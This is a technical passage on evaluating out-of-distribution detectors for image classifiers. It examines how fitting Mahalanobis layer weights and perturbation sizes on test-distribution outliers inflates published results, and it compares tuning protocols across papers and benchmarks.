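Scores from different layers have different scales. For a Gaussian class with $D$ features, the squared distance to the class mean has an average of $D$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2D}$. The five ResNet layers that Gomes and colleagues used have between 64 and 512 features, so the standard deviations would range from about 11 to 32. Real scores can differ more, because Gomes and colleagues found that the covariance matrices of hidden layers are often ill-conditioned, with far less variance in some directions than in others, which can inflate the distance.

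Ordinary logistic regression compensates for differences in scale between layers' scores. Multiplying a layer's scores by 10 divides its weight by 10 and leaves the detector unchanged. The size of a raw weight is therefore a poor measure of a layer's importance. Hsu and colleagues advise standardising the scores before ranking them by their coefficients.

Scale does matter once the loss includes a penalty on large weights, a common form of regularisation:

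$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha, b) + \lambda\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell^2$$

A layer with a smaller spread needs a larger weight to have the same influence per standard deviation. With the Gaussian figures, the penalty for equal influence would be eight times as large for the 64-feature layer as for the 512-feature layer. Without standardisation, the penalty therefore favours wide layers for no good reason.

Some form of regularisation is necessary if a weighted sum of the layer scores separates the tuning images perfectly. Doubling the weights and the intercept then always lowers the loss, so the unpenalised regression has no finite solution. Some outliers are very easy to detect. For networks trained on SVHN, Lee and colleagues detected at least 99.9% of the outliers from Tiny ImageNet and LSUN.

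Regularisation also limits negative weights that result from correlation. As the penalty grows, and with equal numbers of ID images and outliers, the weights become proportional to $\delta$ instead of $S^{-1}\delta$. Another remedy is to forbid negative weights. For the example with a correlation of 0.5 and type A as the tuning outliers, the results are:

| Weights (early, late) | AUROC on A | AUROC on B |
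|---|---|---|
| No restriction: (2.75, −1) | 0.99 | 0.28 |
| No negative weights: (1, 0) | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Very strong penalty: (3, 0.5) | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| Equal: (1, 1) | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Both remedies lower the score on type A by about a point or less and prevent the worst failure on type B, though they don't make the detector good at type B. Even the strongest penalty pulls the weights towards the average effect of the tuning outliers, not towards equal weights.

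### Outliers with a different spread

The equal-covariance assumption is convenient but unlikely to hold for distances. Suppose a layer has 64 Gaussian features, and outliers shift them enough to double the average squared distance from 64 to 128. Even if the features keep the same covariance, the standard deviation of the squared distance rises from about 11 to about 20. Distances also have a long tail of high values.

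When the two covariances differ, the log of the density ratio contains squares and products of the layer scores. Sewak and colleagues point out that logistic regression cannot represent these terms unless they are included as inputs. Lee and colleagues' method uses only the plain scores, so its weighted sum is then not the best possible detector, even for the outliers used to fit it.

Among weighted sums, the one with the highest AUROC for Gaussian scores uses the weights

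$$\alpha \propto (S_0 + S_1)^{-1}\delta$$

where $S_0$ and $S_1$ are the covariances of the ID scores and the outlier scores. *Combining Biomarkers to Improve Diagnostic Accuracy in Detecting Diseases With Group‐Tested Data* attributes this result to Su and Liu. In the original example with independent scores, suppose type A had a variance of 9 in the late layer instead of 1. The best ratio of early to late weight would change from 6:1 to 30:1, although the means stayed the same. The weights thus depend on how much the tuning outliers vary as well as on their average scores. Logistic regression minimises its own loss instead of maximising the AUROC, so it need not find exactly this ratio.

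### How much the tuned parts contribute

Lee and colleagues measured the contribution of each part on the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as both the tuning and the test outliers:

| Detector | TNR at 95% TPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 32.5% | 89.9% |
| ODIN | 86.6% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 54.5% | 93.9% |
| With input perturbation | 92.3% | 98.3% |
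| With layer weights | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| With both | 96.4% | 99.1% |

On this test, the plain score performs worse than ODIN, the best earlier detector. Adding either of the two parts that use outliers is enough to beat ODIN, so the method's lead depends entirely on tuning.

Each part adds about 37 points by itself, but together they add 42 because their benefits overlap. Still, using both leaves 3.6% of outliers undetected, less than half the share that either leaves alone.

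Lee and colleagues also tuned ODIN on outliers, but it had fewer parameters to fit. They chose its settings from 44 combinations of four temperatures and 11 perturbation sizes. For their own detector, they chose from the same 11 sizes and also fitted a continuous weight for every layer.

The ablation does not show how much of the gain depends on tuning, because it tests neither several layers with equal weights nor a perturbation of a size fixed in advance. Either could help without tuning. On X-rays, Anthony and Kamnitsas gained little by optimising the weights, though they used the same weights for two kinds of outlier. Lee and colleagues repeated the tuning with adversarial examples in place of outliers, which lowered the result on SVHN.

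pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.mmahalanobis* implements the weighted sum, but users have to determine the weights themselves, and it does not yet support input perturbation. Running it with equal weights would test a detector that the ablation does not include.

Lee and colleagues report a higher TNR for the Mahalanobis detector than for ODIN on all 18 combinations of network, ID dataset and outlier dataset in their main experiments. The margin ranges from 1 point, for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 with LSUN as the outliers, to 50 points for the same architecture trained on CIFAR-100.

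The outliers used for tuning can also influence the classifier itself. Papadopoulos, Shaikh and Rajati (*Why Should We Combine Training and Post-Training Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, 2019) fine-tuned the network on auxiliary outliers before applying the Mahalanobis detector. Their training method does not need samples of the test outliers, but they considered such samples necessary for the detector, so they also used them to choose the coefficients of the training loss. On the pair in the ablation, TNR rose from 96.4% to 97.3%. The regression can be fitted on any outliers, so the need for test outliers comes from the standard experiment, whose legitimacy is a separate question.

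Fitting weights cannot recover information that the layer scores lack. Gomes and colleagues tested the detector on a wider range of outliers, including textures, scenes, noise and, for the CIFAR networks, the other CIFAR dataset. They tuned it on 1,000 images from each test dataset. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the average true negative rate was 67.2%, whereas Lee and colleagues had reported between 82.5% and 91.4% on three datasets. The 67.2% average had a standard deviation of 28 points between outlier datasets.

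Gomes and colleagues used the 1,000 images both to fit the weights and to estimate the outliers' mean and standard deviation at each layer. Their detector, IGEOOD+, gives the logistic regression each input's distance from the outliers as well as from the ID classes. Its TNR averaged 92.9% over six pairs of networks and ID datasets, compared with 81.1% for the Mahalanobis detector. IGEOOD+ also uses a different distance and the logits, so the outlier statistics may account for only part of this gain. When the detector was tuned on adversarial examples and used no outlier statistics, its advantage was 2.5 points.

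## When tuning on outliers invalidates a result

In Lee and colleagues' ablation, the Mahalanobis detector beat ODIN on SVHN only after they tuned it on other SVHN images. Whether this invalidates the detector's score depends on what the score is meant to measure.

### Two claims from one experiment

Whether information counts as leaked depends on the situation the result describes. That situation is usually clear in ordinary supervised learning, where new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data and a leak reveals something about particular test examples. An outlier detector faces inputs from an unspecified distribution, so even a general idea of what the outliers look like can be a leak.

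Suppose a researcher tunes a detector on 1,000 images of house numbers and tests it on other images of house numbers. The result supports the claim that the detector catches house numbers when its users have examples to tune on, but not the claim that it catches unknown kinds of outliers, because users would have no examples of those.

Zhang and colleagues do not separate these claims, and describe tuning on the evaluation outliers as a breach of basic machine learning principles. This is correct when the goal is to detect outliers of unknown kind, as it is for most researchers. Lee and colleagues, for example, present their method as suitable for "detecting any abnormal samples". They also criticise tuning ODIN on outliers, which they call "often impossible" because nobody knows the outliers in advance.

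For adversarial attacks, Lee and colleagues reported the two claims separately. They tuned the detector either on the same attack they tested ("known attack") or only on the fast gradient sign method ("unknown attack"). The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a simple attack that shifts every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the classifier's loss. On DeepFool images, the AUROC for the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 was 83.4% in both cases. For the ResNet trained on SVHN, the AUROC was 95.7% with the known attack and 72.2% with the unknown attack. Their main results on outliers are not labeled this way, although they also tried tuning on FGSM images there.

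### Why separate images are not enough

Lee and colleagues kept the tuning images out of the test set, but this solves only part of the problem. Let $R_P(\alpha)$ be the expected AUROC of a detector with settings $\alpha$ on outliers from distribution $P$. Tuning on a sample from $P$ gives settings $\alpha_P$ and an AUROC of $\hat R_P(\alpha_P)$ on that sample. If the outliers in use come from another distribution $Q$, the tuning result is too high by

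$$\hat R_P(\alpha_P) - R_Q(\alpha_P) = \big[\hat R_P(\alpha_P) - R_P(\alpha_P)\big] + \big[R_P(\alpha_P) - R_Q(\alpha_P)\big]$$

The first bracket is overfitting to the tuning images. Testing on fresh images from $P$ removes it by estimating $R_P(\alpha_P)$ directly. The overfitting is small anyway when 2,000 images are used to fit about five layer weights and an intercept and to choose one of 11 perturbation sizes. With 1,000 images in each group and a true AUROC of 0.98, the measured AUROC has a standard error of about 0.003. Overfitting would also lower the score on fresh test images, so it cannot explain why a published score is too high.

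The second bracket is the difference between the two kinds of outlier. Using new images or a larger tuning sample doesn't reduce it. A random split of a dataset gives both halves the same classes and the same quirks of collection and processing, such as resizing artefacts.

This bracket also depends on how difficult each kind of outlier is, and it can be negative if $Q$ is easy to detect. Keeping the test outliers fixed isolates the effect of tuning:

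$$R_P(\alpha_P) - R_P(\alpha_Q)$$

If tuning finds the settings with the highest AUROC on $P$, this difference cannot be negative. Logistic regression minimises a different loss, so the difference could be slightly negative in practice, but tuning on the test distribution generally raises the AUROC. In the two-layer example, the difference was 33 points for type B outliers.

### Where tuning outliers can come from

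The less the tuning outliers reveal about the test outliers, the broader the claim that a good result can support:

| Tuning outliers | What a good test result supports |
|---|---|
| The test images themselves | The layer scores can separate these particular images |
| Other images from the test dataset | The detector catches new outliers of a known kind, given examples |
| A related dataset | The detector catches new classes of outlier that resemble known ones |
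| An unrelated auxiliary dataset | The detector catches the tested kinds without examples of them |
| Synthetic outliers | The detector catches the tested kinds without any real outliers |
| None, only ID data | The detector catches the tested kinds without any outliers for tuning |

Results tuned on the test images can still be useful as upper bounds, which is how Anthony and Kamnitsas described the thresholds of their multi-branch detector.

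When the layer weights are fitted on other images from the test dataset, the result shows only that the method detects outliers from that dataset. Weights fitted on SVHN, for example, may respond to the cropping and blur of its photographs as well as to the digits, so success on SVHN does not guarantee that the method would detect digits from another source.

A related dataset can help even if it shares no classes with the test outliers. Outlier Exposure, introduced in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018), fine-tunes a classifier to assign nearly equal probabilities to all classes when given auxiliary outliers. Zhang and colleagues applied it to CIFAR-100 with outliers from 597 ImageNet classes, none of which appeared in the test outliers. Compared with an ordinary classifier's maximum softmax probability, it raised near-OOD AUROC from 80.27%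 to 88.30%, but far-OOD AUROC only from 77.76% to 81.41%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the near-OOD gain to the similarity between the auxiliary images and Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD datasets. Several detectors that used no outliers did better on far-OOD images.

An auxiliary dataset unrelated to the test outliers gives stronger evidence of generalisation. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned an SVHN classifier on small natural photographs and tested it on very different images. The AUROC rose from 96.4% to 99.8% on a set of icons and from 97.9% to about 100% on letters. But the researcher has to choose the auxiliary dataset before seeing the test results, because trying ten and keeping the one with the best test score would also be tuning on the test outliers.

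Anyone can make synthetic outliers without knowing future inputs, but they don't necessarily produce a good detector. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a classifier on images distorted with noise, it quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before. Outliers from a generative network raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's average AUROC only from 88.1% to 89.6%, while further training on real and varied images raised it to 97.2%. Choosing how to generate the outliers by comparing test results would leak information about the test outliers, as choosing an auxiliary dataset that way would.

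Tuning only on in-distribution (ID) data prevents this kind of leakage, although outliers may still have influenced the method's design. No experiment can cover every possible outlier. Good results on six test datasets show that a detector tuned this way can catch those six kinds of outlier, but any claim about other kinds is an extrapolation.

### Rankings and tables

An inflated score misleads anyone who wants to know how well a detector will work in use. The inflation also distorts a comparison between two detectors unless tuning helps both equally.

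Tuning on outliers does not improve the maximum softmax probability, while the Mahalanobis detector has more settings than ODIN that can be fitted to them. Ranking the three by their tuned scores therefore partly reflects how much each can be fitted to the test outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues did not tune for each test distribution, and they warn that their results are not directly comparable with those of researchers who did.

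Papadopoulos and colleagues compared the tuned Mahalanobis detector with a detector based on Gram matrices, which record how strongly pairs of channels respond together. The Gram detector needs no outliers for tuning. On a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with SVHN as the outliers, the Gram detector's TNR at 95% TPR was 81.4%, compared with 91.9% for the Mahalanobis detector. The gap may come from the distance itself or from the SVHN images used to tune the Mahalanobis detector. On five of the nine pairs of ID and outlier datasets, however, the Gram detector had the higher TNR. Those results are easier to interpret because the Gram detector did better without using outliers for tuning.

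The tuning protocol can also change how large a detector's lead appears. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) introduces a detector with nothing to tune. It outperformed existing methods when they were tuned on a different outlier dataset, but the paper claims only "at least comparable" performance when they were tuned on examples of the outliers to be detected.

Tuning on the test distribution also makes tables of results misleading. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues report a TNR of 96.4% on SVHN, 97.1% on Tiny ImageNet and 98.9% on LSUN. They tuned the layer weights and perturbation size separately for each outlier dataset, so the three figures describe three different detectors. A user who doesn't know which kind of outlier will arrive has to choose one set of weights and one perturbation size.

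The average of such a row overstates what one detector can do. For $K$ kinds of outlier,

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max_\alpha R_k(\alpha) \;\ge\; \max_\alpha \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}R_k(\alpha)$$

The left side uses the best settings for each kind of outlier, while the right side uses one compromise for all of them. In the two-layer example, the separately tuned detectors average an AUROC of 0.95, but no single pair of weights averages more than 0.91. Running all three of Lee and colleagues' detectors together would not match the published row either, because their false alarms would add up, as in the multi-branch detector.

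When Hendrycks and colleagues tested the generative method, they avoided this by using the default settings of its code and testing a single network on every kind of test outlier. The method's creators had trained and tuned a new network for each kind.

### Choosing settings by the test average

Researchers can tune on test outliers without fitting a regression. They might choose the layer with the highest average AUROC over all test datasets, then describe the detector as needing no tuning outliers. Choosing a layer this way is a restricted form of fitting layer weights, where one weight is 1 and the others are 0. Comparing every combination of 12 layers and 11 perturbation sizes means choosing from 132 detectors.

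Choosing settings by their average score across the outlier datasets is less harmful than choosing separate settings for each dataset, because one detector has to work on all of them. But the chosen settings are still tuned to the benchmark's mix of outliers. If four of six datasets contain unusual textures, for example, an early layer may get the best average even though it would miss new classes of familiar objects.

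Random variation also inflates selected results. Zhang and colleagues trained three networks on CIFAR-10, and the near-OOD AUROC of the single-layer Mahalanobis detector averaged 84.20% with a standard deviation of 2.40 points. If scores are normally distributed with that spread, the best of five networks would score about 2.8 points above the average. A researcher who reports only that network could present a lucky training run as an improvement in detection.

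The same applies to choosing when to stop training, which scaling to use or which version of a method to publish. Zhang and colleagues use validation outliers to choose training checkpoints and settings, selecting the settings by validation AUROC before running the final test.

### The three-dataset test

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a test called OD-test that separates the tuning outliers from the test outliers by dataset. It works as follows:

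1. Train the classifier, or whatever model the detector needs, on an ID dataset.
2. Choose one outlier dataset and use it with ID validation images to set all of the detector's parameters, including the threshold.
3. Test the finished detector on ID test images and on outliers from a third dataset.
4. Repeat this for all compatible combinations of three datasets and average the accuracy.

The test weights ID images and outliers equally, so guessing is 50% accurate. Shafaei and colleagues recommend datasets whose classes do not overlap. They ran 308 combinations for each method and compared the results with a conventional evaluation on 46 pairs, which used the same outlier dataset for tuning and testing.

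Accuracy dropped most for an ordinary binary classifier, a neural network trained to separate the ID images from one outlier dataset. It was almost perfect on new images from the same two datasets, but its accuracy averaged 68% when the outliers came from a third. ODIN was the best method on larger and more complex images, but its average accuracy was below 80%.

Shafaei and colleagues found that the conventional evaluation generally overestimated accuracy most for the methods that could adapt most to outliers. They did not test the Mahalanobis detector, which has more parameters to fit than ODIN but far fewer than a neural network. If the trend holds, its accuracy should be overestimated more than ODIN's but less than a neural network's.

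The drop in accuracy comes partly from the threshold, which also depends on the tuning outliers. Suppose a score has a variance of 1 in every group and a mean of 0 on ID images, 4 on the tuning outliers and 2 on the test outliers. The best threshold for the tuning outliers is 2, with an accuracy of 97.7%. On the test outliers, the same threshold gives 73.9%, while a threshold of 1 would have given 84.1%. About 10 of the 24 points lost come from the badly placed threshold, and the other 14 from outliers that are harder to detect. AUROC avoids the threshold problem, and a threshold set on ID images doesn't depend on the tuning outliers in this way.

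The supplement to *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019), a version of the paper on the detector with nothing to tune, applies the same principle to ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector. For each tuning dataset, it averages the results over all the other outlier datasets and five networks. The metrics include AUROC, so they measure how well the scores themselves generalise.

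For practical use, Shafaei and colleagues recommend tuning on the widest available variety of outliers and choosing a method unlikely to overfit to them. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that variety mattered when they trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with outliers from different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes. The area under the precision–recall curve, which accounts for the rarity of outliers, averaged 78.5% with ten classes and 85.1% with 30, but going beyond 50 classes barely improved it.

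### How separate the datasets are

Outlier Exposure requires the auxiliary outliers to be disjoint from the test outliers and forbids tuning the method for a particular test distribution. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the weight of the outlier term in the training loss early in their work, using separate validation outliers. They then kept it at 0.5 for all image experiments and 1.0 for all text experiments.

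For the CIFAR networks, the auxiliary outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small photographs from the web. Hendrycks and colleagues removed every image that also appeared in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. But Zhang and colleagues point out that both CIFAR datasets are subsets of that collection. So when CIFAR-100 images serve as the test outliers, the auxiliary images come from the same source and probably show many of the same classes.

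This overlap gave no obvious advantage in one experiment. Hendrycks and colleagues trained PixelCNN++, a model that estimates how probable an image is, on CIFAR-10 and then applied Outlier Exposure. The AUROC rose from 52.4% to 68.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 15.8% to 75.8% on SVHN. The smaller gain on CIFAR-100 does not rule out leakage, since CIFAR-100 images are harder to detect as outliers and have more in common with the in-distribution data.

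OpenOOD v1.5 has a stricter rule that training and test outliers cannot share any classes. Zhang and colleagues introduced it partly because the first version of the benchmark allowed this overlap, which turned detection into ordinary supervised classification.

Their tuning outliers still share a source with some of the test outliers. For the CIFAR networks, this source is Tiny ImageNet. For ImageNet and its 200-class subset, they tune on 1,763 images from OpenImage-O, a varied collection of photographs, and test on the rest. They state that the classes are disjoint in general, but do not describe selecting OpenImage-O images by class.

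The overlap in source affects a large part of the published averages. Tiny ImageNet is one of two near-OOD datasets for the CIFAR networks, so it contributes half of the near-OOD average. OpenImage-O is one of three far-OOD datasets for the ImageNet networks, so it contributes a third of the far-OOD average. If tuning on the same source raised a detector's AUROC on Tiny ImageNet by 4 points, its near-OOD average would rise by 2 points, while detectors without tuned settings would gain nothing. The remaining test datasets allow a cleaner comparison, and Zhang and colleagues publish results for each dataset separately.

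### When the outliers are known

Tuning on outliers from the test distribution is legitimate if users know what outliers to expect and can collect examples. A hospital might know that some of its X-rays will show pacemakers and could use such scans to fit the layer weights. The result would apply to the hospital's actual use of the detector, so there would be no leakage.

However, a hospital with enough examples could instead train a classifier to recognise pacemakers directly. Shafaei and colleagues trained binary classifiers that were nearly perfect, but their outlier datasets contained between 13,000 and 110,000 images. Lee and colleagues used only 1,000 outliers, so the Mahalanobis detector may still be the better choice when examples are scarce. A fair test would give both methods the same outliers. The hospital would also need to check whether tuning on pacemakers made the detector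 miss other unusual scans.

Another defence is that Lee and colleagues followed the procedure already used for ODIN. Tuning both methods on the same outliers was fairer than tuning only one, but neither method's results are evidence of how well it detects outliers of unknown kind.

Their experiment with adversarial tuning is better evidence for the ranking. The Mahalanobis detector tuned on FGSM images had a higher TNR than ODIN tuned on the test kind of outlier in 15 of the 18 combinations. All three exceptions had SVHN as the outliers. Leakage cannot explain the Mahalanobis detector's lead in the other 15, because the detector was tuned without the test kind of outlier.

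### What a paper should report

Readers can judge a result only if the paper identifies the tuning outliers and everything the researchers used them to set, including layer weights, perturbation size, choice of layer, threshold, training checkpoint and network. Describing the tuning outliers as "a separate validation set" is not enough. The paper should state whether the tuning and test outliers share images, classes, an original source or processing steps. It should also report how many alternatives the researchers compared on the test outliers and how much the results varied between training runs.

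A paper should state whether one detector produced all the results or the settings changed between columns of the results table. Competing methods need access to the same outliers. A version with equal layer weights shows how much the fitted weights add. Separate results for each dataset let readers exclude datasets that are too similar to the tuning data.

A table with a row for each set of tuning outliers and a column for each set of test outliers would provide much of this information. For a CIFAR-10 network with SVHN, Tiny ImageNet and LSUN as the outliers, it would have three rows and three columns. The diagonal would show performance on the kind of outlier used in tuning, and the other six cells would show performance on kinds absent from tuning. Each row would describe one detector that someone could deploy. Lee and colleagues had already fitted the three detectors, so they would only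 have needed to run each on the other two test sets.

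## How much results change with the tuning outliers

Lee and colleagues tuned their detector in two ways and tested both versions on the same outliers. One version was tuned on 1,000 images from the test dataset. The other was tuned on ID images altered with FGSM, so it needed no outliers. They did not publish a full table of results across tuning sets and test sets.

### Matched outliers and adversarial images

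The table shows Lee and colleagues' TNR at 95% TPR, in per cent. In each cell, the first number comes from tuning on outliers from the test dataset and the second from tuning on FGSM images.

| Network and training set | SVHN (CIFAR-10 for networks trained on SVHN) | Tiny ImageNet | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 90.8 → 89.6 | 95.0 → 94.9 | 97.2 → 97.2 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 82.5 → 62.2 | 86.6 → 87.2 | 91.4 → 91.4 |
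| DenseNet, SVHN | 96.8 → 97.5 | 99.9 → 99.9 | 100 → 100 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 96.4 → 75.8 | 97.1 → 95.5 | 98.9 → 98.1 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 91.9 → 41.9 | 90.9 → 70.3 | 90.9 → 56.6 |
| ResNet, SVHN | 98.4 → 94.1 | 99.9 → 99.2 | 99.9 → 99.9 |

The average TNR fell from 94.7% to 86.2%, mostly because of five of the 18 combinations, in which it fell by between 20 and 50 points. Three of the five involve the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, and the other two have SVHN as the outliers. In the remaining 13, the TNR changed by less than 5 points, and in two of those the FGSM images led to slightly better results.

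Lee and colleagues concluded that their detector can be tuned without outliers "while maintaining its performance". This fits most of the table, but the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 missed 8.1% of the house numbers with matched tuning and 58.1% without it. The network matters as much as the data here. On LSUN, the DenseNet trained on the same CIFAR-100 images lost nothing, while the ResNet lost 34 points.

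ODIN lost more than the Mahalanobis detector, an average of 11.1 points compared with 8.5, although it has fewer settings. This goes against the trend Shafaei and colleagues found, in which the most adaptable methods depended most on their tuning outliers. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, ODIN's TNR on SVHN dropped from 62.7% to 12.2%, below the 20.3% that the maximum softmax probability reached without tuning.

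ODIN has no layer weights, so its losses must come from the temperature and the perturbation. Lee and colleagues also retuned the Mahalanobis detector's perturbation size, so some of its 50-point loss may come from that rather than from the layer weights.

### Why the gap is not a measure of leakage

It is tempting to read the 50 points as the amount by which leakage inflated the published score. But the gap also depends on how well FGSM images stand in for real outliers. Let $R_P$ now be the TNR on test outliers $P$, and let $\alpha_0$ be settings chosen without any outliers or substitutes for them, such as equal layer weights. Then the gap between tuning on $P$ and tuning on a stand-in $Q$ is

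$$R_P(\alpha_P) - R_P(\alpha_Q) = \big[R_P(\alpha_P) - R_P(\alpha_0)\big] + \big[R_P(\alpha_0) - R_P(\alpha_Q)\big]$$

The first bracketed term is the detector's gain from tuning on examples of the test outliers. The second is the harm from tuning on the stand-in instead, and it is negative if the stand-in helps.

In the earlier two-layer example, the detector caught 64% of type B outliers after tuning on type B, 41% with equal weights and 9% after tuning on type A. Of the 55-point gap between the two tuned detectors, 23 points were gained by tuning on type B and 32 were lost by tuning on type A, a bad stand-in. If the stand-in were instead a third type of outlier with mean scores of $(1, 2)$, the fitted weights would be $(1, 2)$, the detector would catch 56% of type B, and the gap would shrink to 8 points. The amount of leakage would stay the same, because the detector tuned on type B would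 not change.

Without a result for equal weights, nobody can split Lee and colleagues' gap in this way.

FGSM images may be a poor stand-in for OOD images because they show the same subjects as the ID images and are very easy to detect. In a separate experiment on attacks, the tuned detector separated FGSM images from clean ones with an AUROC of at least 99.6% for all six classifiers. If many weightings separate the tuning images almost perfectly, the regression has little basis for choosing one that also works on scenes or house numbers.

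A gap of zero is also hard to interpret. The DenseNet scored 91.4% on LSUN under both procedures, which shows only that tuning on FGSM images happened to give settings as good for LSUN as tuning on LSUN itself. For the networks trained on SVHN, most results were so close to 100% that there was little room for a gap.

Gomes and colleagues repeated the comparison on their wider range of outliers and found a smaller average drop, from 81.1% to 77.0%. The pattern across classifiers was similar. The ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 dropped the most (from 70.4% to 57.4%), followed by the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 (from 67.2% to 60.4%), while the two networks trained on SVHN barely changed. One likely reason for the smaller drop is that the detector misses some of their outliers even after matched tuning, such as images from the other CIFAR dataset, so poor tuning can't lower the scores on those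 outliers as much.

### Tuning on one attack and testing on another

The experiment on attacks also contains a much closer pair of tuning and test data. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats the FGSM step several times in smaller increments, so the two attacks are closely related. Lee and colleagues compared their detector with two others that also rely on logistic regression. KD+PU combines a density estimate in feature space with the softmax confidence, and LID uses the local intrinsic dimension of the features. The table gives the AUROC on BIM images, in per cent, first after training the regression on BIM images and then after training it on FGSM images:

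| Detector | DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KD+PU | 96.8 → 3.1 | 89.7 → 66.9 | 82.3 → 16.2 | 83.7 → 68.9 |
| LID | 99.7 → 94.6 | 98.2 → 68.6 | 96.3 → 95.4 | 96.9 → 55.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 99.8 → 99.5 | 99.2 → 98.3 | 99.6 → 98.9 | 96.9 → 96.4 |

KD+PU had an AUROC of 3.1% on BIM images, which means it almost always rated a BIM image as more normal than a clean one. This is probably because FGSM and BIM move the underlying scores in opposite directions. FGSM's single step may leave the network with low confidence, whereas BIM's repeated steps can push an image deep into the wrong class, where density and confidence are both high. A regression trained on FGSM images would then have learned the wrong sign for BIM images.

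The Mahalanobis detector's performance hardly dropped, so a change of tuning data that severely degrades one detector can have little effect on another. However, the drop was larger for some attacks. With the same FGSM tuning, the detector's AUROC on the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 fell by 0.7 points for BIM and 13.5 points for DeepFool (from 91.6% to 78.1%).

### Layer weights fitted on one dataset at a time

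Adversarial images are an unusual kind of tuning data. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, used real outliers and varied only the dataset on which they fitted the layer weights. They used ResNets trained for three tasks, MIDOG (microscope images of tissue), PhaKIR (video frames from endoscopic surgery) and ImageNet. For each task, they fitted a weighted sum over the network's four blocks on each outlier dataset in turn, and tested each fit on all the task's outlier datasets.

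The weights varied substantially with the tuning dataset. Early blocks received the most weight for some of the MIDOG outliers, middle blocks for some of the PhaKIR outliers, and late blocks for ImageNet. The chest X-ray experiments had shown a similar conflict between artificial squares and rings, and these results show it between real datasets.

The weights also differed between SSB-Hard and NINCO, which are both near-OOD datasets for ImageNet. Tuning on a near-OOD dataset may therefore not give the right weights, even if we know that future outliers will resemble the training classes.

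Fitted weights also depend on the scale of the scores, so comparing them between early and late blocks, or between MIDOG and ImageNet, is unreliable. Comparing the same block's weights across tuning datasets is safer because the scale of its ID scores stays the same.

Mislabelled images could also explain the difference between SSB-Hard and NINCO, although mislabelling alone should not shift the weights much. Krumpl and colleagues inspected the SSB-Hard images that their detector most confidently accepted, and found many that were nearly indistinguishable from ImageNet classes, such as a cruise liner that matched "ocean liner". If a share $c$ of the tuning outliers were really random ID images, the difference in mean scores would shrink from $\delta$ to $(1-c)\delta$. Its direction would not change and, in the Gaussian model, neither would the ratio between the ideal weights. However, the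 fit would become noisier, and real overlap is not random, so mislabelling remains a possible explanation.

For each tuning dataset, Krumpl and colleagues give the mean FPR95 over all the test datasets, including the one used for tuning. This measures how well a set of weights works overall, which is what a user needs to know, but it makes the benefit of matched tuning hard to see. If there were five test datasets and matched tuning lowered FPR95 by 20 points on one of them, the mean would fall by only 4 points, and worse results on the other four could easily cancel that out.

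### When fitted weights fail on their own dataset

Krumpl and colleagues also ran the full detector with fitted layer weights on several benchmarks, using each benchmark's own tuning outliers. The average AUROCs, in per cent, were:

| ID data | Mahalanobis, last layer only | Mahalanobis, fitted layer weights |
|---|---|---|
| MIDOG | 78.1 | 96.9 |
| PhaKIR | 73.7 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.7 | 91.8 |
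| CIFAR-100 | 63.8 | 78.2 |
| ImageNet | 89.8 | 54.4 |

The paper attributes the fitted detector's collapse on ImageNet to its sensitivity to the tuning data, and warns readers to treat its results with caution. The detector's results on medical images are probably due in part to representative tuning outliers.

Poor transfer between outlier datasets doesn't explain the results for individual ImageNet outlier datasets well. The benchmark's protocol takes the ImageNet tuning outliers from OpenImage-O, so if poor transfer were the whole problem, the detector should still work on the rest of that dataset. Its AUROC there was only 56.3% with a ResNet-50, compared with 92.1% for the last layer alone. With two transformers it was 40.9% and 47.5%, which is below chance, while the last layer reached 91.0% and 87.2%.

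Weights fitted on a dataset should do better than chance on new images from it. A regression that includes the last layer could also come close to that layer's result by giving the others no weight. Something must therefore have failed before the weights were transferred. The covariance estimates in the early layers may have been ill-conditioned, or the regression may not have converged on scores of very different sizes. The collapse is a good reason to distrust this version of the detector on ImageNet, but weak evidence about the effect of changing the tuning outliers.

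Comparing scores between papers also reveals little about tuning. In 2018, Lee and colleagues tuned on Tiny ImageNet, and their ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 detected other Tiny ImageNet images with an AUROC of 98.2%. Krumpl and colleagues also took their tuning outliers from Tiny ImageNet, but obtained 65.7% with a smaller ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. Both detectors were tuned on examples from the same source as the test outliers, so that advantage cannot explain the gap of more than 32 points. The networks differ, the images may have been prepared differently, and the newer benchmark keeps the tuning classes separate from the test classes. Any of these could contribute to the gap.

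### Other detectors and their rankings

In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) tuned several recent detectors on different outlier datasets from OpenOOD and measured FPR95 on each test dataset for a DenseNet and a ResNet-18. The results varied so much with the tuning dataset that the ranking of the detectors could change. They did not evaluate Lee and colleagues' layer-weighted Mahalanobis detector, so their experiments show how serious the problem is for post-hoc detectors in general, but not for that method.

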